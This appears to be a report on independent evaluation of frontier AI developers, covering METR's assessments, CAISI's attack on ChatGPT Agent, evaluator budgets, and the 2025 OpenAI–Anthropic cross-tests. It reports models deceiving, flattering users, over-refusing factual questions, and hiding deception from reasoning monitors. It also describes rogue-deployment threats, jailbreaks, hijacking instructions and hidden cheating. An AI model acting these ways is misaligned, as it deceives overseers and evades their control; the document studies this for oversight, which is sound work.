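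METR and Anthropic were closer than the headlines suggested. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 was also slightly below two, and it described progress in October, about three months after the period Anthropic had assessed. They mainly disagreed about what to do when an estimate is too uncertain to show which side of a threshold a company is on. Anthropic had told the public that it was below the threshold, while METR thought the uncertainty itself was worth reporting. METR's approach is safer for an early warning, because a company that waits for clear proof may have little time left to prepare.

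McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with the company's analysis. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its planned share sale that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, so METR's assessment may not have been the reason. Some outside researchers also changed their views. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, said he had been seriously wrong.

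### An assessment of four companies

In early 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself instead of waiting to review a company's risk report.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast that AI was improving. METR used this information, its own tests, and public research to assess whether agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made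 them very hard to find and shut down. METR expected hiding and protecting such deployments to become easier for agents within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use in the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more editorial freedom than in earlier work, when it had to submit some of its reports for approval.

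METR is unusually frank about the limits of this freedom. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

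METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with these companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it hid a major danger. But readers can't tell which company had the weakest monitoring. Customers and governments would want to know this, and a regulator with legal powers could have less reason to leave it out.

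### A government institute's attack on a product

CAISI, the American government's institute, challenged OpenAI more directly with the attack on ChatGPT Agent described earlier. Its staff got past the product's safeguards, so they did not need to argue about whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

OpenAI could repeat CAISI's attack, so nobody had to trust CAISI's judgement the way readers must trust the judgement METR made in November. A successful attack also settles a narrower question, whether a particular protection failed, while METR was trying to estimate a rate of progress and its causes. If CAISI's attack had failed, that would have been only weak evidence that the product was secure.

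### What each challenge required

The cases differ most in whether the evaluators could have made the same challenge from outside.

| Challenge | What the evaluator needed | Possible without inside access? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 might have bad motives without writing them down | Careful reading | Yes |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Careful reading | Yes |
| Anthropic's survey could not show a very low risk | The exact questions and answers on offer | Not fully |
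| One employee never answered the key question | Private correspondence with Anthropic | No |
| Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D, whatever the survey showed | METR's own tests and months of public use | Yes, after release |
| "Less than a factor of 2" hid an estimate of 1.97 | The private risk report and simple arithmetic | No |
| Anthropic's faster progress had continued after Mythos | Scores for unreleased models | No |
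| Internal agents could start small rogue deployments | Tests of internal models, and information about monitoring | No |
| An attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent | CAISI's own attacks | Probably, since the product was public |

Several of the challenges that required inside access were technically simple. It takes no technical expertise to see that an unanswered question is not a "no", or that 1.97 is close to two. METR could raise these challenges because it could compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private documents and records. Experience training a frontier model would have added little to these checks, though it might have helped METR decide which records to request.

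Experience of building models could have helped more in November, when METR had to judge what was causing the acceleration and whether anything would stop it. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who, in its view, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring such acceleration. The researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR controlled its conclusions but depended on people at Anthropic to help interpret complicated evidence. Anthropic's own staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so more experience of building models would not necessarily have settled the question.

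The November assessment was also less independent than METR's tests of Opus 4.6. METR chose how to analyse the benchmark scores, but Anthropic had produced the scores for its unreleased models. If Anthropic had tested one of those models badly, METR might not have noticed. METR could have reduced this risk by running a few of the benchmarks on the models itself.

In its 2025 review, its spring 2026 review and its November review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low or very low. METR's strongest criticism is a "critical issue", a problem serious enough to overturn a conclusion, and it marked no problems as critical in the first two reviews. The spring review came closest, since METR would probably have marked some as critical without its outside evidence. Anthropic accepted corrections to its evidence in these cases, but it did not face an evaluator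 who thought one of its models was too dangerous to use.

Other researchers can repeat METR's statistical work on public models. In November, the economist Karthik Tadepalli did a similar analysis, using public data to compare Anthropic's progress with its rivals'. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the parts that rely on redacted evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making Anthropic's secrets public, but it would need the skills and time to spend months inside the company.

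## Staff, money and computing power

A second evaluator with the same access to Anthropic as METR would need researchers who could use that access, and METR can't find enough of them for its own work. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but that there were too few suitable people to hire. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarises the interview in Chinese. METR had about 35 employees at the time, and governments, companies and religious groups had asked for its help.

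### What evaluators and developers have to spend

In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. That is about ten times the 2024 rate, but donors may spread their commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income may have grown by less. In October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each cost $600,000 a year, including equipment and office space, $71 million would pay for 50 people for more than two years. This fits Barnes's claim that money isn't the main limit.

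The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, has far less money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that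 the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Money probably explains part of the difference, but the Trump administration had also sidelined CAISI. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

These amounts are tiny for a frontier developer. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, when its revenue was $2 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR's $71 million is about one day of that revenue. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Even if its revenue had stayed at the March level all year, that loss would imply spending of about $38 billion, more than 400 times the British institute's budget. The leading developers employ thousands of people, according to CNBC.

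The difference in computing power is just as large. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier estimates, training a model like Grok 4 takes about 350 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 AI chips and could supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, so one such training run would occupy the whole machine for more than seven years. In 2023 the British government promised the institute's forerunner priority access to national machines like this one. Such a machine is too small to train a rival to Grok 4, but it could have plenty of computing power for checking it.

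### A yearly budget for checking one model

The table estimates what an outside laboratory would need each year to check one frontier model in depth. In the low case, the laboratory tests selectively and uses the developer's computers for anything that requires the weights. In the high case, it holds the weights itself and repeats much of what the developer's own safety staff do. The estimates use the earlier assumption of $3 an hour for GPU time and the run prices of the Zero Energy cyber range. The amounts of work are guesses, so the table is more useful for comparing the items than for predicting actual costs.

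| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 people at $400,000: $10m | 60 people at $700,000: $42m |
| AI agents for the staff | 3 large investigations at $400,000: $1.2m | 48 researchers at $528,000: $25.3m |
| Secure hosting | Protection for the laboratory's own systems: $0.5m | Guarded site and idle chips: $19.3m |
| Elicitation fine-tuning | 10 RL runs of 8,300 GPU-hours: $0.2m | 100 RL runs of 25,000 GPU-hours: $7.5m |
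| Expert answers and unpublished software vulnerabilities | 1,000 answers at $200, 5 vulnerabilities at $50,000: $0.5m | 10,000 answers at $300, 20 vulnerabilities at $100,000: $5m |
| Evaluation runs | 1,000 at $168: $0.2m | 10,000 at $429: $4.3m |
| Interpretability | Autoencoders for four layers, five attempts: $0.1m | Autoencoders for every layer (600,000 GPU-hours) and storage: $3m |
| **Total** | **About $13m** | **About $106m** |

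The low case has five people for each of the four kinds of claim and five more to run the computers and security. The high case has 12 for each. Their cost includes salaries, taxes, benefits and office space. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's job postings offer up to $503,000, so a total cost of $700,000 for a senior researcher is reasonable.

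AI agents are a large expense. The low case allows for three investigations the size of the one that followed the Hugging Face attack. The high case assumes that the laboratory's researchers use AI as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in October 2026, at about $2,400 a day. That comes to $528,000 per researcher over 220 working days, which is more than METR's top advertised salary, according to Business Standard. Researchers at a laboratory that can't afford this may work much more slowly than the people they are checking.

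Evaluators may need unpublished vulnerabilities, known as zero-days, to test whether a model can exploit them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An evaluator who wanted to buy them responsibly told Axios that he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer replied that its model could find new ones on the open internet, which would avoid the cost but would mean running the experiment on other people's software.

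Spending on staff and their AI agents makes up nearly nine-tenths of the low total and almost two-thirds of the high one. GPU time for fine-tuning and interpretability comes to less than a tenth of the high total, even with 100 reinforcement learning runs. If chips cost $6 an hour instead of $3, the low total would rise by $0.3 million and the high total by about $19 million, half of it for idle chips.

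Secure hosting is the least certain item. In the high case, fine-tuning and interpretability use 3.1 million GPU-hours. A laboratory with its own chips can't use them all the time, because new models arrive in bursts. If the chips are idle half the time, the laboratory needs about 700 of them, and the idle hours cost $9.3 million. The other $10 million is for the building, guards and security staff. A site that could keep out another country's intelligence service might cost a lot more.

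The low total is close to all the contributions METR received in 2024 and to CAISI's current funding. The high total is near Obernolte's figure for CAISI and exceeds the British institute's annual budget, which has to cover many models. At the same price per GPU-hour, the 350 million GPU-hours for training Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion. A year of thorough checking therefore costs between 1% and 10% as much as that single training run, and a smaller share if the run's cost included staff, failed attempts and earlier experiments.

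Checking four developers this way would cost between $50 million and $425 million a year, which governments could easily afford. Hiring the 100 to 240 people needed would be harder, given that METR has struggled to fill a team of fewer than 50.

### Who should own the computers

A developer can supply computing power quickly. Its machines already hold the weights and run the real training software, so an evaluator who wants to restart training from a checkpoint has little choice but to use them. But the developer can see what the evaluator runs, and can refuse a request or delay it until after the model's release.

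METR acknowledges that developers have given it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator whose engineers rely on free tokens every day has more to lose by annoying a developer than one that gets them only during an assessment. At the level of usage in the high case, free tokens would be worth $25 million a year.

Governments accept similar help. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million of model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the government's own contribution. Accepting credits is less awkward for the lab than it would be for the AI Security Institute, because the lab's main job is to detect biological threats. But the arrangement shows that even a rich government may prefer credits to paying full price.

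If an evaluator owns the computers, the developer can't cut off or watch its work, but has to let the weights leave the developer's systems. METR's experience suggests that a small nonprofit would find them hard to protect. Thieves stole METR's key for public models and, according to a hostile blog post, *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, more than the entire Hugging Face investigation used. METR (2026) disclosed a second incident, in which a bug in a public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data, and METR learned of it from a stranger. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but a developer would reasonably want much better monitoring before it handed over a frontier model.

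National supercomputers have enough capacity. Britain offers some startups up to a million GPU-hours each on its largest AI machines (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*). Evaluators would need less than a tenth of that in the low case. In the high case they would need about three times the full million, or between 6% and 7% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. But a machine shared with universities and startups is a poor place to keep a frontier model's weights, so a government would have to separate and guard part of it.

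Most evaluators would probably do best with a mix of the developer's machines and their own. They could use the developer's machines for work that needs the weights, under a contract that fixes the amount of computing in advance so that the developer can't reduce it if the results look bad. They could use their own machines to practise on open-weight models and develop tests in private. Only an evaluator that seriously suspects the developer of tampering with results would need its own copy of the weights.

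Anthropic thinks funding for outside evaluation should eventually come from government or a common pool, CNBC reports, but for now it is paying Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is about $200 million a year each, nearly twice the high budget above, although it covers more than evaluation. The companies also already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. This seems right, because a consultancy could lose far more from a damaged partnership than from a cancelled evaluation.

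### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

When Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He supported the arrangement but thought Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision undermined its case, because large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of examined procedures. METR's six people would have to read an employee's volume of documents while also designing their own tests, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. In his own field, he has seen two auditors find real problems in the parts of a large system they had time to reach, while nobody learned anything about the rest.

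The usual reply is that AI agents can do most of the reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, reading a million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each would cost about $70,000. The real price might be several times higher, because agents on long tasks mostly reread text they have already processed, and developers charge less for that than for new text. A well-funded evaluator could still afford it.

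Checking what the agents find takes longer. In the earlier example, a classifier searching a million rollouts for one kind of misbehaviour flagged about 10,000, nearly all of them harmless. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 800 hours, or three to four weeks for all six people. A second AI pass could cut this time a lot, but only if the evaluators trust it to discard the harmless rollouts and keep the rest.

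The evidence on whether outside evaluators should rely on AI agents is discouraging. According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Newer models may well be better at reading than the ones the investigators used, but they may also be better at hiding things.

The six people can measure some of these errors by adding transcripts with known misbehaviour to the pile. If they add 100 and the agents find 90, the agents' true success rate on similar transcripts is probably between 83% and 95%. The test provides little evidence about misbehaviour that the evaluators haven't thought of, and it won't reveal an agent that recognises the planted transcripts and tries harder on them. It is still much better than trusting the summaries.

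Krell's objection is strong against any claim that METR has audited Anthropic as a whole, but weaker against narrow conclusions. The work of two and a half people over 11 weeks was enough for METR's November assessment, which Anthropic largely accepted. The same team could not also have checked the company's RL graders, its protection of the weights and its monitoring of internal agents in that time. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

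### Competition for researchers

METR can compete with developers on advertised salary. Ottenheimer quotes a METR posting for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher to study the risks of AI that improves itself, according to IBTimes UK. But developers also give many employees shares, which can become worth more than their salaries, and METR has none to give. Developers' researchers also get to work with new models long before most evaluators see them.

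Governments have a harder time recruiting experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short periods of government service. This would bring in people with current knowledge of frontier training, who would leave before it became outdated. But CAISI's staff would often be assessing companies they had just left or hoped to join.

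CAISI has recruited some people from developers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to lead the centre. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Anyone at a developer who is considering a government job now has to weigh that risk as well as the lower pay.

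Staff also move from evaluators to developers. Of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni had worked for Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak for the UK AI Security Institute. According to CNBC, both say they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An evaluator who loses a researcher to a developer gains a contact there who understands what evaluators need, but that contact is much less useful if employees are afraid to talk. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues worried OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

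## Rival developers, public laboratories and open models as other ways to get a peer

Evaluators struggle to hire people who have trained frontier models because most of those people work for developers. Developers could instead check each other's work, as Los Alamos and Livermore do. A government or charity could also train its own models, so that its reviewers gain that experience on the job. Or evaluators could practise on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine without permission.

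### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through public APIs, and each relaxed some of its external filters so that they wouldn't block the other's tests. Each had only black-box access and did not see the other's weights, activations or training records.

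*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4 took 250 short instructions, invented a scenario for each, and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was grading.

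GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs, when their standing instructions encouraged it, and the auditing agent usually only had to ask. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. All the models except o3 agreed too readily with users, sometimes even with users who seemed delusional. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, although a different auditing agent, which chose its own lines of attack, found no such advantage. Bowman and colleagues found no egregious misalignment in any model from either company.

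OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at keeping secrets in their instructions and at obeying those instructions when a user contradicted them. They resisted jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

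OpenAI also put the models through 13 simulated situations that tempted them to deceive someone, with 100 runs of each. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deception. In the examples OpenAI examined, o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception while deceiving. This would be useful to Anthropic because a monitor that searches the reasoning for such words could miss the deception.

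The results let each company check its own testing against a second method. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. But some of Anthropic's tests went beyond OpenAI's usual ones, for example by checking whether a model would report its users' wrongdoing to journalists.

### Experts with unfamiliar models

Testing each other's models wasn't easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both had trained frontier models. Anthropic had built its scaffold for Claude, and the scaffold presented tools to the models as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of transcripts. The scaffold also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which could have made o3 and o4-mini look less capable than they were.

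This affected a test of sabotage, in which a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own tools, so it may not mean that Claude was the more dangerous model.

OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias. Its staff had developed most of the deception scenarios by looking for situations where OpenAI's smaller reasoning models misbehaved, and its tests of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that had fooled particular OpenAI models. Claude models may have weaknesses that these tests didn't look for, so both companies warned against precise comparisons.

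Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that required seeing the models' private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read and quote Claude's. Neither company tested the other's chat product or its unreleased models. By the time they published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

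METR, a nonprofit that had never trained a frontier model, later had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought, than Anthropic had to any of these models. This put METR in a better position to test a frontier model than Anthropic, which had trained several.

The exercise also depended partly on outsiders. Apollo Research had helped OpenAI design the deception scenarios, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, helped arrange the exercise. OpenAI suggested that the British and American government institutes could be especially useful for building and standardising the software used in such tests.

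### Rivalry and legal risk

After the exercise, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he hoped cross-testing would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. But in their report, Bowman and colleagues, including Carlini, expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use could be easier to expand.

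The companies came close to another agreement, but accounts differ. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described negotiations as under way in September 2026. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests the deal had fallen short. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he relies on a second-hand summary. Neither company appears to have published a second round of tests.

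Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the agreement, it would have covered only commercial models, accessed through an API. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that neither company could have retained the other's data from the tests. This would have protected the developers, but a tester who has deleted the transcripts can't recheck them when someone disputes a finding.

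In a more ambitious proposal that month, Elon Musk called for the leading American companies and "three or four" Chinese ones to run safety tests on each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He compared this to having competitors mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. His rivals had not agreed to the plan.

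They had commercial reasons to hesitate. A rival that finds a weakness in a model also learns how to compete with it. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper model of its own, a practice called distillation. iAfrica reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the 2025 tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

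A rival's warning also creates a legal record. If the developer releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, lawyers can use the record to show that the developer knew about the danger. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because companies can avoid the record by refusing to take part. But if testing were mandatory, the record would be an advantage, because it would make warnings hard to ignore.

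Testers might also be biased. A company could exaggerate its rival's faults to win customers, or two companies could go easy on each other so that both look safe. The laboratories' reviews of each other's weapons worked partly because no funding depended on the outcome. Companies competing for the same customers can't easily create that condition.

### Does competition law forbid it?

Competition law stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver and said the company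 had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Current and former officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* mostly think existing law leaves room for this kind of work. They point to a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which says companies can usually share technical information about threats, as opposed to information about prices, output or plans. Telling a rival how to make its model produce malware seems close to what that statement allows. It would be much riskier for the two companies to agree that neither will release its next model until both have fixed the problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal restriction on output, and that existing law only partly protects joint research.

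So antitrust law is probably a bigger obstacle to companies acting together on a dangerous result than to their finding one. Companies may still want written assurance before they cooperate. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

### Shared blind spots

Developers may also miss the same problems because they work in similar ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both use reinforcement learning, inspect their models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and use AI models as graders. In Anthropic's tests, Claude generated the scenarios, played the user and scored the results, so a kind of misbehaviour Claude doesn't recognise could have gone undetected in either company's models.

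Los Alamos and Livermore reduced this problem by keeping codes with different physics. AI developers, by contrast, compete partly by copying what works, and their researchers often change employers. An evaluator who has never worked for a developer may ask more basic questions, such as why anyone expects a model's written reasoning to be honest.

### Laboratories that train open models

A public laboratory could gain experience of training models without a product to protect. Some organisations already train models and publish nearly everything about them. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, makes the OLMo models. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre made Apertus, released in September 2025. For both, anyone can download the weights, training code and intermediate checkpoints, and obtain or reconstruct the training data.

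The estimates below cover pretraining only and use the same rule for training compute and the same chip speed and price as the earlier ones.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $13 million |

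Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute to train as Apertus and more than 400 times as much as OLMo. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap between these open models and the newest frontier models is probably larger.

Pretraining also matters less than reinforcement learning for many safety claims. Ai2 publishes the data and code for its reinforcement learning too. For an updated version of OLMo 3, it extended one reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $340,000 at the assumed price, which a well-funded evaluator could afford.

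### The case for an evaluator that trains models

A laboratory that keeps training models would have much of the tacit knowledge outsiders are said to lack, and wouldn't have to rely on what former developers remember.

The laboratory would also have a baseline. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor gave fewer warnings about cheating after a change in training, and says the model has become more honest. The laboratory could train two small models, rewarding one for honest work and the other for cheating in ways the monitor misses. Warnings would fall for both. The laboratory could then compare the two models' rollouts to work out what else to ask the developer for. It could also repeat a run with one change, which is usually too expensive at a frontier developer's scale.

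A public laboratory might also attract researchers who don't want to spend all their time checking other people's work, because they could do their own research during the long gaps between assessments.

### The case against

The main objection is that small runs don't teach people enough about large ones. A laboratory could get closer to the frontier, but the cost rises quickly. A run with a tenth of Grok 4's compute would take about 35 million GPU-hours, or nearly nine months on the whole of Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer, and developers would have moved on by the time it finished. It would cost about $100 million before paying for staff and failed attempts, which is about the high estimate for a year of checking a frontier model.

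A public laboratory that kept up with frontier developers would create other problems. Publishing its methods could help every developer move faster, and publishing its weights could give everyone dangerous abilities. If it kept them secret, it would look like another competitor. A government that had spent billions on the laboratory might want it to become a national champion, and the laboratory's reviewers would then have a reason to find fault with rivals.

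These objections are much weaker against a laboratory that trains small models with published methods. It would add almost nothing to the race, and one training run the size of Apertus would cost about as much as the low estimate for a year of checking. Its staff would miss problems that appear only at the frontier, but they would learn how training works and what its records look like.

Building a near-frontier model also wouldn't give a laboratory the right to inspect other developers' models. Without access to Los Alamos's test data, Livermore's designers would have known a great deal about nuclear weapons in general but much less about the W76. A government with $100 million to spend on checking developers would probably learn more from paying for staff and computing to examine their records than from building a model, provided it could get the records.

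### What evaluators can learn from open-weight models

Evaluators can also work on capable models without paying to train them. CAISI did this in September 2025 with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own servers, so it needed no contract with DeepSeek and had no release deadline to meet.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

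The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, presented these results as proof of American dominance. That is a reason for other researchers to check the results, which they can do because they can download the same weights. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outside researchers can no longer repeat tests of it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. An evaluator can therefore practise on an open model much like the closed models of about four months earlier. But such estimates rely on benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of whether an open model is as good as those closed models at recognising tests or hiding its intentions.

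Skills learned on open models carry over to closed ones better than findings do. An evaluator can learn to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model without damaging it, to train probes and autoencoders, and to keep hundreds of chips working. It can also plant a hidden behaviour in an open model and check whether its tools find it. The code needs some adapting for a closed model, but the experience remains useful. The same experience would also have helped outsiders who wanted to repeat OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

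The evaluator must train a new probe on the closed model's activations, because a direction that indicates test recognition in one model has no meaning in another with different weights. Rates of misbehaviour measured in one model also don't apply to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Applying those results to a different company's model is even harder.

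Open weights also don't include the model's training history. DeepSeek's published papers describe its methods, but outsiders don't have its full training data, reward definitions or rollouts, so they can't check whether training rewarded cheating. OLMo comes with detailed training records, but its abilities are far below the frontier.

### Comparison with embedded evaluation

The table compares embedded evaluation with the three alternatives on the four abilities of a technical peer. It assumes that the rival developer has the kind of access OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025, and that the other organisations have no special access to closed models unless they are embedded.

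| Ability | Rival developer | Public laboratory | Evaluator practising on open weights | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a developer's result | Tests of released models | Published training methods, on a small scale | Tests and fine-tuning of open models | Tests and analyses that the agreement covers |
| Use a second method | A full set of in-house tests | Training experiments of its own | New tests and tools, ready for closed models | Its own tests, usually on the developer's computers |
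| Find evidence the developer did not offer | Behaviour of released models | Possible explanations to look into | Evidence about open models only | Training records, internal models and staff, within the agreed scope |
| Show that a conclusion does not follow | Yes, with a commercial interest in doing so | Yes, by training a counterexample | Yes, by fine-tuning a counterexample | Yes, including by comparing public claims with private records |

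Embedded evaluators have the clearest advantage in finding evidence. A rival with API access could not have discovered that Anthropic's private estimate was close to two, or that one employee hadn't answered the key question in its survey. But embedded evaluators may not know what to look for in a large collection of rollouts, and the other approaches can help with that.

For example, an evaluator could use OLMo's code to train a small model with a faulty grader, then apply a developer's published fix. If the model learned to hide its cheating, the evaluator would have examples of hidden cheating. It could then test its search tools on a larger open-weight model with the same planted fault before using them at the developer's offices. The evaluator could do the practice runs without anyone's permission, but its work at the developer's offices would still depend on the developer letting it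 see the right rollouts.
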